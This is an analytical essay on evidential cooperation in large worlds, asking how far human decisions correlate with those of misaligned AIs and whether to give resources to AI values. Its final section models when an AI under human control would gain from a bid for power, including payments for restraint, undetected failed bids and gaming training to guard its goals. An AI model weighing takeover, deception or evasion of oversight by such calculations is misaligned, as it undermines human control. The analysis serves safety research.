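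If entanglement is this fragile, entangled agents probably have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. Buhler compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. Convergent evolution sometimes produces strong resemblances between unrelated species, but common descent is the more usual explanation. In another of his examples, Alice before lunch seems obviously more likely to decide as Alice does after lunch than a random agent elsewhere in the universe who accepts ECL but has no common origin with her. Because genes and experiences also shape what people value, the agents entangled with Alice will tend to want what she wants.

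The example shows that Alice correlates most strongly with her near-copies, which Finnveden accepts. He points out that these near-copies needn't account for most of her influence, because a little evidence about each of a far larger number of agents can add up to more. This depends on how quickly her influence falls as agents become less similar to her. The next table uses invented numbers to compare a slow decline with a steep one. In both cases, Alice's influence over unrelated agents is the same whether or not they share her values.

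| Distant agents | Number | Influence over each, slow decline | Extra cooperators | Influence over each, steep decline | Extra cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of Alice, with her values | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Unrelated agents with her values | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Unrelated agents with other values | 99,000,000 | 0.001 | 99,000 | 0.000001 | 99 |

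With a slow decline, nearly all the extra cooperators have other values, whereas with a steep decline, five in six are near-copies. If cooperating spreads its benefits evenly over everyone's values, as in Chi and Aldred's model, Alice should cooperate only if this produces more than about 1.5 times as much value as defecting in the slow case, or about 83 times as much in the steep case.

Buhler's conclusion therefore doesn't require values to affect how an agent reasons. It is enough that entanglement is fragile, because the near-copies that stay entangled with Alice happen to share her values. But he treats entanglement as all or nothing for simplicity, which leaves out the weak correlations that ECL relies on. For example, a mood that changes Alice's verdict one day in ten lowers her correlation with other versions of herself but doesn't remove it.

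Buhler has another argument for readers who think they do correlate with some agents who want other things. Those agents would have reached the same decision by one of a few narrow paths, and he thinks it would be very surprising if agents of every sort were equally likely to take those paths. The agents who correlate with you may therefore have different values from ECL's supporters in general. If a civilization made crystals because they are popular among winning AIs, the AIs correlated with it might want something else, and it would be benefiting AIs whose decisions its own decision gives no evidence about. To avoid this, it would have to work out which AIs reason as it does before asking what they want.

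### The part of your influence you can use

Two agents can be correlated in ways that neither can use. Suppose a kind woman donates to charity without having thought about acausal influence. Her donation is evidence that similar people elsewhere are kind and donate too. But she can't use this correlation, because she isn't aware of it and would have donated anyway.

Suppose she hears about the connection and donates because of it. Her reasoning no longer resembles that of kind people who have never heard the argument. Oesterheld describes a similar effect with a wet lawn. Wet grass is normally evidence that it has rained, but it is weaker evidence if you know that a sprinkler has watered the lawn, because the sprinkler already explains why the grass is wet. If the argument for ECL explains why she donated, her donation is much weaker evidence that she or anyone else is kind. It may still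 be evidence about how others respond to that argument.

An agent's total acausal influence includes every correlation between her choice and choices elsewhere. Her usable influence is the part she can direct by reasoning about it, and it plausibly extends only to agents who also take acausal influence seriously. This would exclude an AI that has never considered acausal influence, even if it closely resembles her in other ways.

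This doesn't necessarily defeat the case for cooperation in a large world. Oesterheld assumes for the sake of argument that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us on the decision whether to cooperate. If a billion others do, and our cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we can still expect ten million more cooperators. He accepts that some of our help will go to agents who give nothing back.

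Counting only usable influence might even favour ECL with agents who have other values, because you lose the correlations that depend most on shared background once you start to reason about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that your total influence over an agent who shares your values is 0.10, with 0.08 from similar temperament and upbringing and 0.02 from responding alike to the argument for ECL. Your influence over an agent with other values is 0.01, all of it from responding alike to the argument. You then have a tenth as much total influence over the second agent as over the first, but half as much usable influence.

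But temperament and upbringing may also affect how an agent responds to the argument. If a generous person finds ECL convincing partly because it tells her to be generous, her acceptance is evidence about other generous people in particular. Buhler's point about moods similarly concerns how people respond to an argument after hearing it. To estimate the usable ratio, we would need to know how much an agent's verdict on ECL depends on the reasoning and how much it depends on traits correlated with its values. Finnveden's argument that the case reads the same for everyone supports the role of the reasoning, while DiGiovanni's and Buhler's doubts are reasons to take the role of those traits seriously.

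### A wager on wider correlation

Treutlein (2018), in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, proposes wagers in favour of the view that ECL has practical implications. One of them favours higher correlations. Nobody knows how far correlation extends, but far more depends on your choice if it is evidence about many agents who aren't copies of you than if it is evidence only about your exact copies, who are comparatively few. On this argument, you should act mainly as though the wider correlation holds, even if you think it fairly unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues later proposed a similar wager for EDT.

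A reader of Finnveden's post objected to this wager because agents who aren't exact copies of you may still strongly share your values, as Treutlein himself notes. Suppose, for illustration, that you are 99% confident that cooperating brings about 1,000 extra cooperators, all near-copies with your values. You give a 1% chance to a broader view on which it brings about a million, half of whom have other values. In expectation, that is 5,990 extra cooperators with your values and 5,000 with other values. The broader view accounts for most of both figures despite its low probability, so the wager succeeds. But you gain from cooperating only if your values benefit from each cooperator with other values more than about 1.2 times as much as they lose from each cooperator who shares them.

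Suppose one percentage point of the 99% goes instead to another broad view, on which cooperating also brings about a million extra cooperators, all with your values. The expected number of extra cooperators with your values rises to 15,980, while the number with other values stays at 5,000. For cooperating to be worthwhile, your values now have to get about 3.2 units for every unit they lose. Both broad views imply that your choice bears on a million agents, so the size of the stakes is no reason to prefer one over the other. You need an independent reason to think that correlation extends to agents with other values.

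Buhler allows that there may be a wager in favour of assuming that you correlate with some such agents. He adds that the gains could be large even if they are a tiny proportion of the agents entangled with you, provided the total number is enormous or infinite. But a larger population increases the losses as well as the gains, so it doesn't make an exchange worthwhile if the terms are too poor for your values.

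Large numbers also don't remove the risk in this wager. Oesterheld points out that if each ball in a box of a million has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. By the same reasoning, a small chance of influencing each agent can make it almost certain that you influence many. But this requires the chances to be largely independent. Whether correlation extends across values is a single question about how minds work, and if the answer is no for one AI, it is probably no for most of them. Someone who cooperates because of a 1% chance that the answer is yes has a 99% chance of getting nothing from agents with other values.

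### Acting without knowing the signs or sizes

These estimates assume that influence across values is zero or positive. It might be negative, in which case giving would be evidence that AIs keep more for themselves. Oesterheld doubts this is common, because an agent would have to reach the same conclusion as you and then do the opposite. He doesn't expect evolution to produce many minds like that.

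He also gives a mathematical argument. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the covariance between two agents' choices, which measures how far they go together, lies between −1/4 and 1/4. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so not everyone can be opposed to everyone else. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For an average agent in a population of a million, the covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −0.25, but they could add up to nearly 250,000. Unless you have reason to think you are unusual, your possible positive influence is much larger than your possible negative influence.

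That result holds for the population as a whole and allows strong opposition between groups. For example, the million agents could be divided into two equal groups, with each agent always agreeing with its own group and always doing the opposite of the other. Each agent's covariances would then add up to exactly −0.25, which the bound permits. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that human-aligned and AI-run civilizations are opposed in this way. But there is no obvious reason why an AI would be less likely to accept an argument because humans had accepted it.

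Cooperation could also do harm by influencing agents who help values opposed to yours. Suppose you conclude that more ECL in the universe would be bad by your values, because it would help agents who want the opposite of what you want, and so you abstain. Opponents who reason as you do will ask whether more ECL would be good by their own values, conclude that it would, and keep cooperating. You then suffer the harm and lose whatever you could have gained by taking part. Abstaining helps only if it is evidence that your opponents abstain too, and there is little reason to expect that when the same reasoning leads them to take part.

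Buhler is more concerned about our ignorance of which values to help. He thinks we should start by assuming that we can't identify the values of the agents entangled with us, and that pursuing our own values is therefore the best way to serve any compromise, because there are many more ways to promote something none of those agents wants than something they do want. He thinks that to do better, we would need extremely accurate simulations of how agents come to be entangled with us, which would probably use up more resources than the exchange could bring in. He also doesn't think there are any obviously beneficial things we could do instead. He quotes Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that such efforts, undertaken with our current understanding, would probably look very misguided in hindsight even if the decision theory behind them turned out to be right.

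How much this ignorance matters depends partly on how you think people should represent it. Finnveden averages over his uncertainty to get a single figure. Others would say the evidence supports only a range, for example that influence across values is between a twentieth and a half of influence within them. In Chi and Aldred's model, cooperating is better if the ratio is above about one third. Someone who averages can compare her figure with that threshold, but someone whose range includes it gets no answer. DiGiovanni thinks many people interested in these topics have been too quick to accept that beliefs should always be precise probabilities, and anyone who agrees with him has reason to be suspicious of Finnveden's 10%.

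A civilization that doesn't know what effects following ECL would have can't avoid that uncertainty by ignoring ECL. If acausal influence exists, keeping all its resources for its own values is also evidence about what others do, and the civilization doesn't know how large those effects are either. But it does know what its own values are, whereas a gift to other values can fail because they are the wrong ones, because nobody correlated with the giver holds them, or because the correlation is too weak. This seems a good reason to avoid large gifts based on detailed guesses about what AIs want. It is a weaker reason against small gifts, where the possible loss is small and the receiver might gain a lot.

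A later civilization might be able to reduce its ignorance by building many minds with different goals, giving each the argument for ECL, and recording how far their verdicts depend on those goals. This would be direct evidence on the question that divides Finnveden and DiGiovanni. But, as with Oesterheld's postal worker, learning what others decide would reduce the civilization's own influence, a danger that Finnveden also mentions. In the illustration with Laplace's rule, observing 27 decisions cut the effect of your own choice on your estimate from 1/3 to 1/30. A civilization that ran thousands of such trials might learn that minds with different values do respond alike to the argument, but its own response would then be hardly any evidence of how others respond. To avoid this, it would have to stop at a rough answer or commit to a policy before it saw the results.

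## Which human decisions correspond to which AI decisions

Acausal influence holds between particular decisions, so two agents can correlate on one choice and not on another. Identical twins may be nearly certain to make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but still order different lunches. Similarly, an AI might respond to the argument for ECL just as a person would, but never face a decision like that person's. We therefore can't say how strongly humans correlate with AIs without specifying which humans, which AIs, and which decisions we mean.

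Three comparisons bear on whether to give anything to AI values. The first is between people today, who are deciding how to build AI, and a misaligned AI that is still in training. The second is between people today and a misaligned AI that has already taken over its civilization (an AI in power). The third is between a later human-aligned civilization with superintelligent advisers (an advised civilization) and an AI in power. The AIs in these comparisons are all far away, and AIs on Earth matter here only as samples of what AIs are like.

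| Decision-makers | Minds | What they know | Options and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People today and an AI in training | Brains and artificial networks, though on Earth the networks learn from human writing | Neither knows who will win, and both know little about distant minds | People choose how to build AI, while the AI chooses whether to comply, deceive or bid for power |
| People today and an AI in power | Different in kind and very far apart in ability | The AI knows that it won and may be able to predict people | People choose research and rules, while the AI divides up galaxies |
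| An advised civilization and an AI in power | Both rely on superintelligent machines, which have different goals | Both know who won at home and a great deal about minds in general | Both divide up galaxies |

### Why Finnveden ranks AIs below evolved aliens

Finnveden ranks misaligned AIs below evolved aliens because both the AIs' minds and their decisions probably differ more from ours. Finnveden has also written a post on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs.

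An example that Finnveden uses elsewhere shows how the decisions differ. People today can put slightly more effort into aligning AI with their own values, or slightly more into making AIs cooperative towards distant civilizations. Any species about to build advanced AI can face the same choice and weigh it in much the same way. An AI in power doesn't face this choice unless it is building a successor.

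People have seen that minds like their own can come to care about reducing suffering or creating happy lives. Finnveden thinks this strengthens the case that people's decisions correlate with those of distant agents who hold these values. People have no comparable evidence about AIs that have taken over and value something like crystals.

Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave us reason to weigh a random AI's values more than half as much as our own. He discounts AI values by how much less AIs correlate with us than agents who share our values do, so this is roughly a guess that we have at most half as much influence over a typical AI as over those agents. He gives the same upper limit for random aliens, although he is more inclined to cooperate with them. In a footnote, he adds that he is judging the arguments as they stand, and that on reflection he might find it just as reasonable to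 cooperate with misaligned AIs as with evolved species that haven't yet built advanced AI.

Which human decisions correspond to which AI decisions depends on which of his two reasons carries more weight. If the main obstacle is that AIs have a different kind of mind, the decisions of people today correspond poorly to those of any AI, whatever either is deciding. But if the main obstacle is that AIs face different decisions, an advised civilization's decisions could correspond more closely to those of an AI in power than to those of a species that has only just invented computers.

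### People today and an AI in power

An AI in power can turn galaxies into crystals or into homes for happy people. People today can do neither, but they and the AI could still be taking the same action, in Finnveden's abstract sense, if both adopt the same procedure for finding a fair policy.

However, a person can follow such a procedure only very roughly. Finnveden leaves open whether a sincere approximation is evidence that other agents use much more advanced versions, and what happens if more sophisticated agents would change the procedure a great deal on reflection. Suppose people resolve to help all cooperators, while every AI that thinks for long enough decides to deal only with agents who can work out the whole bargain. The people's resolution would then be evidence about other agents who follow rough rules, but not about AIs in power.

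People and AIs in power also differ in what they know about each other. Under EDT, you can influence only what you haven't yet learned. An AI in power could study the species that built it and may be able to simulate others. It can't observe a person in a distant galaxy, but if it knows that three in a hundred young civilizations act on ECL, its own choice won't change that figure. People have no comparable knowledge of AIs in power, so they may have influence over such AIs that the AIs don't have over them.

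In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out what evidential reasoners do when influence runs only one way. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice raises by 0.5 the probability that Bob makes the matching choice, Bob's does the same for Carol, and Carol's for Alice. None of them has influence in the other direction.

Alice does better to pay Carol, who influences her, than Bob, whom she influences. Paying Carol is evidence that Bob pays Alice, who influences him, so Alice expects 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 for her dollar, a gain of 50 cents. If she paid Bob instead, that would be evidence that he pays Carol, which does nothing for Alice. Finnveden concludes that an evidential reasoner benefits the agents who think they can influence her, because she wants the agents she influences to do the same.

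If AIs in power don't think they can influence people today, then people today have no evidential reason to serve those AIs' values, however much influence people have over the AIs. Finnveden adds that one-way influence can sustain cooperation only if it runs in a closed circle, as it does with Alice, Bob and Carol, or perhaps along an infinite line. A circle seems unlikely when a difference in knowledge is what makes the influence one-way. If more capable agents can predict less capable ones, influence runs from the less capable to the more capable. The most capable agents can then influence only one another, so they have no evidential reason to give anything to less capable agents.

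This extends Finnveden's result beyond the cases he proves it for. He assumes that agents can't learn anything that correlates with one another's choices, and expects many more exceptions without that assumption. An AI in power might also predict young civilizations poorly, particularly if their decisions depend on chance political events. Still, this comparison offers the least reason of the three to expect correlation in both directions.

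Finnveden also asks which evidence Alice should collect before she pays. Suppose that each influence in the circle is equally likely to be complete or absent, and that Alice can find out about one of them for 10 cents. If she checks whether she influences Bob and pays Carol only if she does, she pays 50 cents on average. But Bob, following the same policy, pays her only if he finds that he influences Carol, so she expects 75 cents from him and gains 15 cents after paying for the information. If she instead checks whether Carol influences her, and pays only if so, Bob's matching policy is to check whether Alice influences him. He then pays exactly when her choice affects his. She expects $1.50 from him, still pays Carol 50 cents on average, and gains 90 cents after paying for the information.

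By this reasoning, a human-aligned civilization should care more about whether AIs in power have influence over it than about whether it has influence over them. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. The two questions have the same answer when both sides are in the same position. People hope this is roughly true of an advised civilization and an AI in power.

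### An advised civilization and an AI in power

Both of Finnveden's reasons for doubt are weaker here, because the advisers are AIs and both sides are deciding what to do with galaxies. The adviser and the AI in power might even come from nearly the same training process. For example, two distant laboratories might happen to train AIs in the same way, with small accidents leaving one AI caring about people and the other about crystals. The two AIs could still reason about decision theory in almost the same way, which would make them at least as likely as any other pair of agents with very different values to respond alike to the argument for ECL.

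A civilization's decision may be less like an AI's if its AI advisers only advise. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to recommend giving or keeping, and its recommendation raises by 0.5 the probability that an AI in power makes the same choice. If the citizens overrule the adviser one time in five, for reasons of their own, the civilization's decision raises that probability by only 0.3. If they overrule it half the time, the decision provides no evidence about the AI's choice. When the citizens settle the matter themselves, the civilization's decision resembles a human decision more than an AI's.

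The more serious difficulty is that superintelligent agents know so much. Suppose a civilization thinks it equally likely that careful reasoners do or don't find the case for ECL convincing. If they do, nine in ten civilizations of every kind give, and if they don't, one in ten do. The civilization's own decision is evidence about which is true. If it gives, it expects 82% of AIs in power to give, and if it keeps everything, it expects 18% to. Now suppose its advisers become 99% sure, before it decides, that careful reasoners find the case convincing. It then expects about 90% of AIs in power to give if it gives, and about 83% if it doesn't. In this invented example, learning more about the argument reduces the civilization's influence from 64 percentage points to about 7.

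That loss doesn't by itself rule out an exchange, because the civilization's influence over other human-aligned civilizations has fallen by the same proportion. The ratio of cross-group to within-group influence therefore stays the same.

The ratio changes if the civilization learns more about one group than the other. A civilization that has studied captured AIs for centuries might predict AIs in power very well and other human-aligned civilizations less well, which would leave it with relatively little influence over AIs. One that has mostly studied its own history might be better at predicting civilizations like itself, which would raise the ratio. Nobody knows which is more likely. If both sides could predict exactly what everyone does, neither would have any influence, and each would do best to keep everything.

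Other kinds of knowledge make cooperation easier. Finnveden gives a game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Either can take a test that shows whether their mutual influence is 0.5 or only 0.1. If both results are equally likely (an assumption added here for illustration), their expected influence is 0.3, so paying $1 brings in only 90 cents on average and isn't worthwhile. If they both take the test and pay only when the influence is 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents before paying for the test, so it is worth taking if it costs less than that.

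The test might reveal, for instance, whether Bob uses an algorithm like Alice's. Finnveden proves that, on his assumption about prediction, evidence of this kind leaves expected influence unchanged on average and only separates the cases with more influence from those with less. But Alice has to avoid evidence about the choice itself. If she treats her own decision as already settled when she asks how much influence Carol has over it, she will always conclude that Carol has none, and so she would never help anyone.

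A superintelligence may find it hard to learn about another mind's algorithm without learning what that mind chooses, because if it knows the algorithm in full and can run it, it can find out the choice. Two advised civilizations that wanted to preserve their influence might study how AIs in power are built but refrain from computing what those AIs do. DiGiovanni's doubts about correlation across values probably apply to superintelligences too, which is a further reason for caution.

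### Why the decision to hand over may matter more

An agent that expects to learn too much can try to bind its later self or its successor. This affects the comparison between human and AI decisions, because an evidential reasoner doesn't generally want its successor to cooperate with the agents that the successor itself correlates with.

Finnveden illustrates this with a game in which Alice and Bob each deploy a machine as their successor, and each machine can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a machine that never pays or one that uses her original beliefs to work out whether its paying would be good news for her. Two machines of the second kind would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob deploys one, and she doesn't think her own choice of machine is evidence about his.

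The reasoning machine would pay, since half of $10 is more than $1. But Alice deploys the machine that never pays. Whatever Bob has deployed, his machine's decision doesn't depend on which machine she chooses, so she is better off by a dollar. (Neither side can see what the other has deployed. If they could, the reasoning machine would be much the better choice.)

An early misaligned AI might be in Alice's position. If it sees no correlation between its decisions and those of human-aligned civilizations, it has reason to build a successor that gives those civilizations nothing, even if the successor would have reasoned almost exactly as their superintelligent advisers do. If it does see a correlation, Finnveden's argument implies that it would want its successor to benefit the agents its decisions were correlated with when it handed over control. The successor would keep investigating who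 those agents were, but its own new correlations wouldn't affect whom it helps. The same holds for people who decide what their superintelligent advisers will aim at.

If early agents can bind their successors, we may need to compare the decisions of people designing their first powerful advisers with those of an AI designing its successor. Both designers know little about minds elsewhere, and both want to pass their values on to a more capable mind that they can't fully check. Both could also leave that mind free to cooperate or prevent it from doing so.

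They may also not yet know which of them will end up with power. Finnveden notes that learning this too early can ruin a bargain in which the winner helps the loser, though ECL depends less on this ignorance than an updateless bargain does.

An AI in training, however, works under observation and may suspect that any apparent chance to build a successor is a test. Its developers can also alter it if they dislike what it decides, whereas people who set AI policy don't expect anyone to rewrite their minds for choosing wrongly. Many AIs in training may also never consider acausal influence, in which case they make no decision about ECL for ours to correlate with. If the early agents can't bind their successors, or don't try to, the decisions that matter are again those made by an advised civilization and an AI in power.

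### What human writing does to an AI's reasoning

Developers on Earth train language models on a great deal of human writing, which includes debates about Newcomb's problem and may well include papers on ECL. An AI that learned to reason from this writing could respond to the argument for ECL much as human readers do. Earth's AIs would then be more like us than we would expect from the difference between brains and artificial networks.

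But two systems can agree on familiar cases while working quite differently. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the example of image models, which seem to classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways. Someone can alter a picture so that it fools the model but wouldn't fool a person. The essay argues that such a model can still be reliable enough for practical use. For ECL, the worry is about unfamiliar cases. Deciding whether to turn a galaxy into crystals for unseen strangers is far from anything people have written about from experience. Later training that rewards an AI for succeeding at tasks could also move its reasoning away from the human patterns it started with.

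An AI also learns from human writing what people decide. A model that has read a thousand people's reactions to the argument for ECL learns much less about people from its own reaction. So training on human text could make an AI more like people while reducing its influence over them, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. People who have read little of what AIs think about ECL don't lose influence over AIs in the same way. This might produce a mild form of the one-way influence that meant Alice, Bob and Carol needed a circle.

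None of this carries over directly to AIs that aliens built. If aliens also train their AIs on their own writing, those AIs will reason like aliens and resemble us only as far as their builders do. Finnveden guesses that our influence over evolved civilizations that don't share our values is a third of our influence over agents that do. If an AI built by such a civilization retains half of its builders' link to us, our influence over the AI is a sixth of our influence over agents with our values. An AI that resembles us only through its builders can't match us better than they do, which supports Finnveden's ranking of AIs below evolved aliens. An AI could match us better than its builders only if advanced minds come to reason alike for other reasons, for example because some ways of reasoning work better everywhere.

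A large enough world contains species whose history and writing are very close to ours, and some of these species have lost control of AIs trained on that writing. These AIs are probably a tiny fraction of all AIs in power, but our decisions may be much better evidence about what each of them decides than about what a typical AI in power decides. If most of our influence over AIs is over this group, ECL gives us a reason to serve what they want, even if the typical AI in power wants something else. Earth's own AIs would be a fairly good guide to what this group wants.

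### What a language model's answers can reveal

One can ask a language model what it would do in Newcomb's problem. Its answers can show whether it understands the problem, for example by correctly working out what EDT recommends, and which choice it says it would make. The two are separate, since a model might correctly work out what both EDT and CDT recommend and state a preference for either.

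A model's stated preference for EDT doesn't show that its choices are correlated with human choices, even if people and models state that preference at the same rate. Suppose that 70% of people and 70% of models say they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. If a person's answer is unrelated to a model's, learning that she would take one box leaves the chance that a given model would do so at 70%, so she has no evidential influence over the model's answer. A model's preference for EDT is still relevant, because an AI that ignores non-causal evidence won't cooperate on ECL's grounds. But it satisfies only one condition for the exchange, and the model may not act as it says when something is at stake.

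Researchers could measure the correlation by writing a hundred new versions of the argument for ECL and giving each one to people and to models, with neither group seeing the other's verdicts. They could then check whether the versions that persuade people also tend to persuade models. Suppose a panel of people accepts 50 of the versions, and a model accepts 30 of those and 20 of the rest. The model's chance of accepting a version is then 60% if the panel accepted it and 40% if the panel rejected it, a difference of 20 percentage points. If a second panel of people, who share the first panel's values, accepts 40 of the 50 and 10 of the rest, the difference is 60 points. The first panel's decisions would then be a third as much evidence about the model as about other people like themselves.

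These figures are invented, but such a trial would at least estimate the right quantity. Researchers would need to repeat it from the model's side, comparing how well one model's verdicts predict people's verdicts with how well they predict the verdicts of other models with the same goals. If that ratio were also a third, the product of the two sides' gains from an exchange would have to exceed nine. The estimate would apply only to present models and to arguments they judge in tests, where they give up nothing by accepting the case for ECL. An AI in power that accepted it would have to give up resources it could have turned into crystals.

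## What the argument implies for an AI considering a bid for power

ECL could affect whether an AI that humans still control tries to take power, as well as how much an AI already in power decides to share. If human-aligned civilizations are going to spend some resources on AI values, an AI gives up less by leaving humans in charge, and it may conclude that trying to take power isn't worth the risk.

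### A model of the choice

This illustrative model uses invented numbers and doesn't come from the literature. Let full control be worth 1 by the AI's values, and let h be what a human-aligned future is worth by those values, including any share that humans devote to them because of ECL. A bid for power succeeds with probability p, and making it subtracts k from the value of the outcome whether or not it succeeds.

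Suppose humans pay the share whatever the AI does, so that a failed bid still leaves it with h. Restraint is then worth h, and a bid is worth p + (1 − p)h − k. The AI does better by bidding when

p(1 − h) > k.

With a one-in-ten chance of success and a loss of 0.02 from bidding, the share h has to exceed 0.8 to deter the AI. The share is a weak deterrent because the AI still gets it if the bid fails, which happens nine times in ten, and doesn't need it if the bid succeeds, since it then controls everything.

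The model assumes that the AI chooses rationally and is roughly right about its chances. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the same assumptions and concludes that an AI will try to take over only if it sees a realistic chance of succeeding.

Much depends on k. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make a dozen at most before its developers caught and modified it, or 10<sup>70</sup> if it hid its aims and later took part in a successful takeover. Compared with 10<sup>70</sup> paperclips, hardly anything it could lose today matters, so k is close to zero unless a bid now would spoil a better chance later. If k is zero, no unconditional share smaller than the whole will deter the model from making a bid.

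Carlsmith contrasts this with a model that wants to make at least one paperclip. It could use galaxies for spare paperclips and for computers to recheck the count, but it can get nearly all of what it wants right away, so h is close to 1. According to *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, AIs that would be mostly satisfied with a millionth of the universe can probably expect that much without being promised it. If such AIs helped to prevent a takeover in the hope of a reward, at least one person in a thousand would probably want to give them at least a thousandth of his or her resources in return. The size of the share matters most for AIs between these extremes.

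### Payment that depends on conduct

Now suppose humans give the AI 0.12 if it refrains from bidding and nothing after a failed bid. A bid is worth 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the AI does better by refraining. Any share conditional on restraint is enough if it exceeds p − k, here 0.08. An unconditional share has to exceed (p − k)/p, here 0.8, which is ten times as much because the bid has a one-in-ten chance of success.

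The next table converts these thresholds from amounts of value into amounts of resources, using the same kinds of returns as before. In the logarithmic case, the civilization again has a billion times the resources at which value begins.

| The AI's returns to resources | Share that deters it if humans pay regardless | Share that deters it if humans pay only for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 8% |
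| Square-root | 64% | 0.64% |
| Logarithmic | 1.6% | About five billionths |

We can compare the middle column with the gifts that ECL might support. When influence across groups was a tenth of influence within them, the best gift to AI values was nothing with linear returns, 1% with square-root returns and 9% with logarithmic returns. If a fifth of the gift goes to this AI's goal, h is about 0.04 with square-root returns and 0.81 with logarithmic returns. So a share that humans give regardless could be just enough to deter an AI with logarithmic values, but would barely affect one with square-root values.

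A gift on ECL's grounds belongs in the middle column. In a comment on Redwood Research's post on deals, a reader describes an ECL reason for helping early AIs. In some places, people with different values from yours may be in power while their early AIs share your values. Helping your own early AIs is then evidence that those people help theirs. The reader adds that you would want to do this no matter how the early AIs behave. The same holds if you give because of what AIs in power elsewhere want, since your own AI's behavior doesn't change how many of them there are.

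An unconditional share can even weaken a conditional one. Suppose humans would give the AI 0.05 in any case and add 0.07 for restraint. The AI still gets 0.12 if it refrains, but a bid is now worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.125, so it bids. To deter it, humans would have to raise the conditional part above 0.075. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes a related point about AIs that want very little. Developers may be morally obliged to satisfy such AIs unconditionally, but doing so leaves them less to offer in return for help.

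One difficulty with conditional payment is trust. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers offering half of all future resources to AIs that share one goal and value resources linearly. Humans might follow through only half the time, and the AIs might halve the value again because they can't trust the evidence they see. The offer would then be worth an eighth of the future to them, which might prevent a bid with a 10% chance of success. Humans would lose a great deal, and the author is hesitant about making such an offer.

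Humans also have to find out whether the AI refrained. According to *A taxonomy of barriers*, they could probably confirm this only in retrospect. In the example with 0.12, suppose a failed bid goes unnoticed with probability u, and the AI still collects its payment. The bid is then worth 0.08 + 0.108u, so restraint is better only if humans detect at least about 63% of failed bids. If humans wrongly deny payment to more than a third of the AIs that refrained, refraining is worth less than 0.08, the value of a bid when every failure is detected.

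Withholding a payment isn't a threat, since it leaves the AI no worse off than if humans had never made the offer. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* advises against trying to deter or punish AIs with anything worse, because that would be the opposite of looking for mutually beneficial arrangements.

### A successor whose goals have drifted

An AI that can't take over yet may hope that a later version of itself will. That helps the AI only if the later version still wants what it wants, and its developers will keep changing it through training. Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, examines whether the AI could protect its goals by gaming its training, or performing well for strategic reasons so that training alters those goals less.

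In the strict version of the hypothesis, the AI's goals stop changing once it starts to game its training. Carlsmith doubts this. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain according to how well he stacks. The altruist would probably end up caring about bricks for their own sake. In the looser version, the goals still drift, but not so far that the AI loses interest in the outcome. A paperclip maximizer might become a maximizer of blue paperclips, which has to spend some of its resources on paint. The original AI would much prefer that successor to an AI with unrelated goals, but if training turned it into a staple maximizer, the successor's victory would be worth nothing to it.

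Let d be the value to the AI's present goals of having the successor in power. The gain from a successful bid is then d − h instead of 1 − h, so the AI has reason to work towards one when

p(d − h) > k.

Carlsmith describes three generations of a model, of which only the third can escape. The first gains from gaming its training only if its goals pass to the second and then to the third. If each transfer has a one-in-four chance of preserving the goals, and a successor with any other goals is worth nothing to the first model, d is about 0.06. If h is 0.05, the expected gain before subtracting the bid's downsides falls from 0.095 to 0.001, and the bid is no longer worth making.

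In this example, the drift matters more than the share. With k at 0.02, the bid wouldn't have been worthwhile even if h had been zero, since its expected gain would have been only 0.006. The share changes whether the bid is worthwhile only if k is between 0.001 and 0.006. Values of k that low are plausible for an AI that is only gaming its training. Carlsmith notes that a model's other motives will probably also favour behaviour that earns high reward, in which case gaming requires few sacrifices.

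Sharing power with other AIs has the same effect as drift. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model at a second-tier laboratory foresees a general AI uprising. It expects so many AIs with different values to be competing by then that it might get only a small part of the power, or none. If its values were linear and it got a tenth of the power, its d would be 0.1.

The case for restraint is weaker if h comes only from ECL, because human-aligned civilizations would then be serving the goals of AIs in power, and those goals are themselves the result of drift. Suppose that, by the time any AI wins, its goal is equally likely to be any of 20, including the present one, so d is 0.05. If human-aligned civilizations give a share S of their resources to AI values and divide it equally among the 20 goals, an AI with linear values gets S/20, which is always less than 1/20. It would therefore prefer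 the drifted successor if trying for power had no downside. With square-root returns, h exceeds d once S is above 5%. With logarithmic returns, an S of 1% makes h about 0.63.

### What restraint would be evidence of

An AI that reasons evidentially considers its own case and also what its restraint indicates about others. Its restraint may be evidence that human-aligned civilizations give more to AI values, which is a reason to hold back. But it is also evidence that other AIs with the same goal hold back and so give up their own chances of power, which is a reason not to.

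To compare the two, keep the 20 equally common goals and suppose that every civilization builds one AI that could bid. For each AI with a given goal, there are then 20 civilizations that might devote S/20 of their resources to that goal, or S in total if its values are linear. Each AI with that goal that holds back loses 0.08, assuming it would otherwise get nothing from humans. Let r be the AI's influence over a human-aligned civilization's decision to give, relative to its influence over AIs with its own goal. In a large world, where its own bid hardly counts, restraint pays if

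r × S > 0.08.

S has to exceed 80% if r is one tenth, and 24% if r is one third. Diminishing returns within each civilization make the condition much easier to meet, because 20 small gifts are then worth more than one large one. With square-root returns and S at 1%, the 20 gifts are worth about 0.45 in total, and r only has to exceed 0.18.

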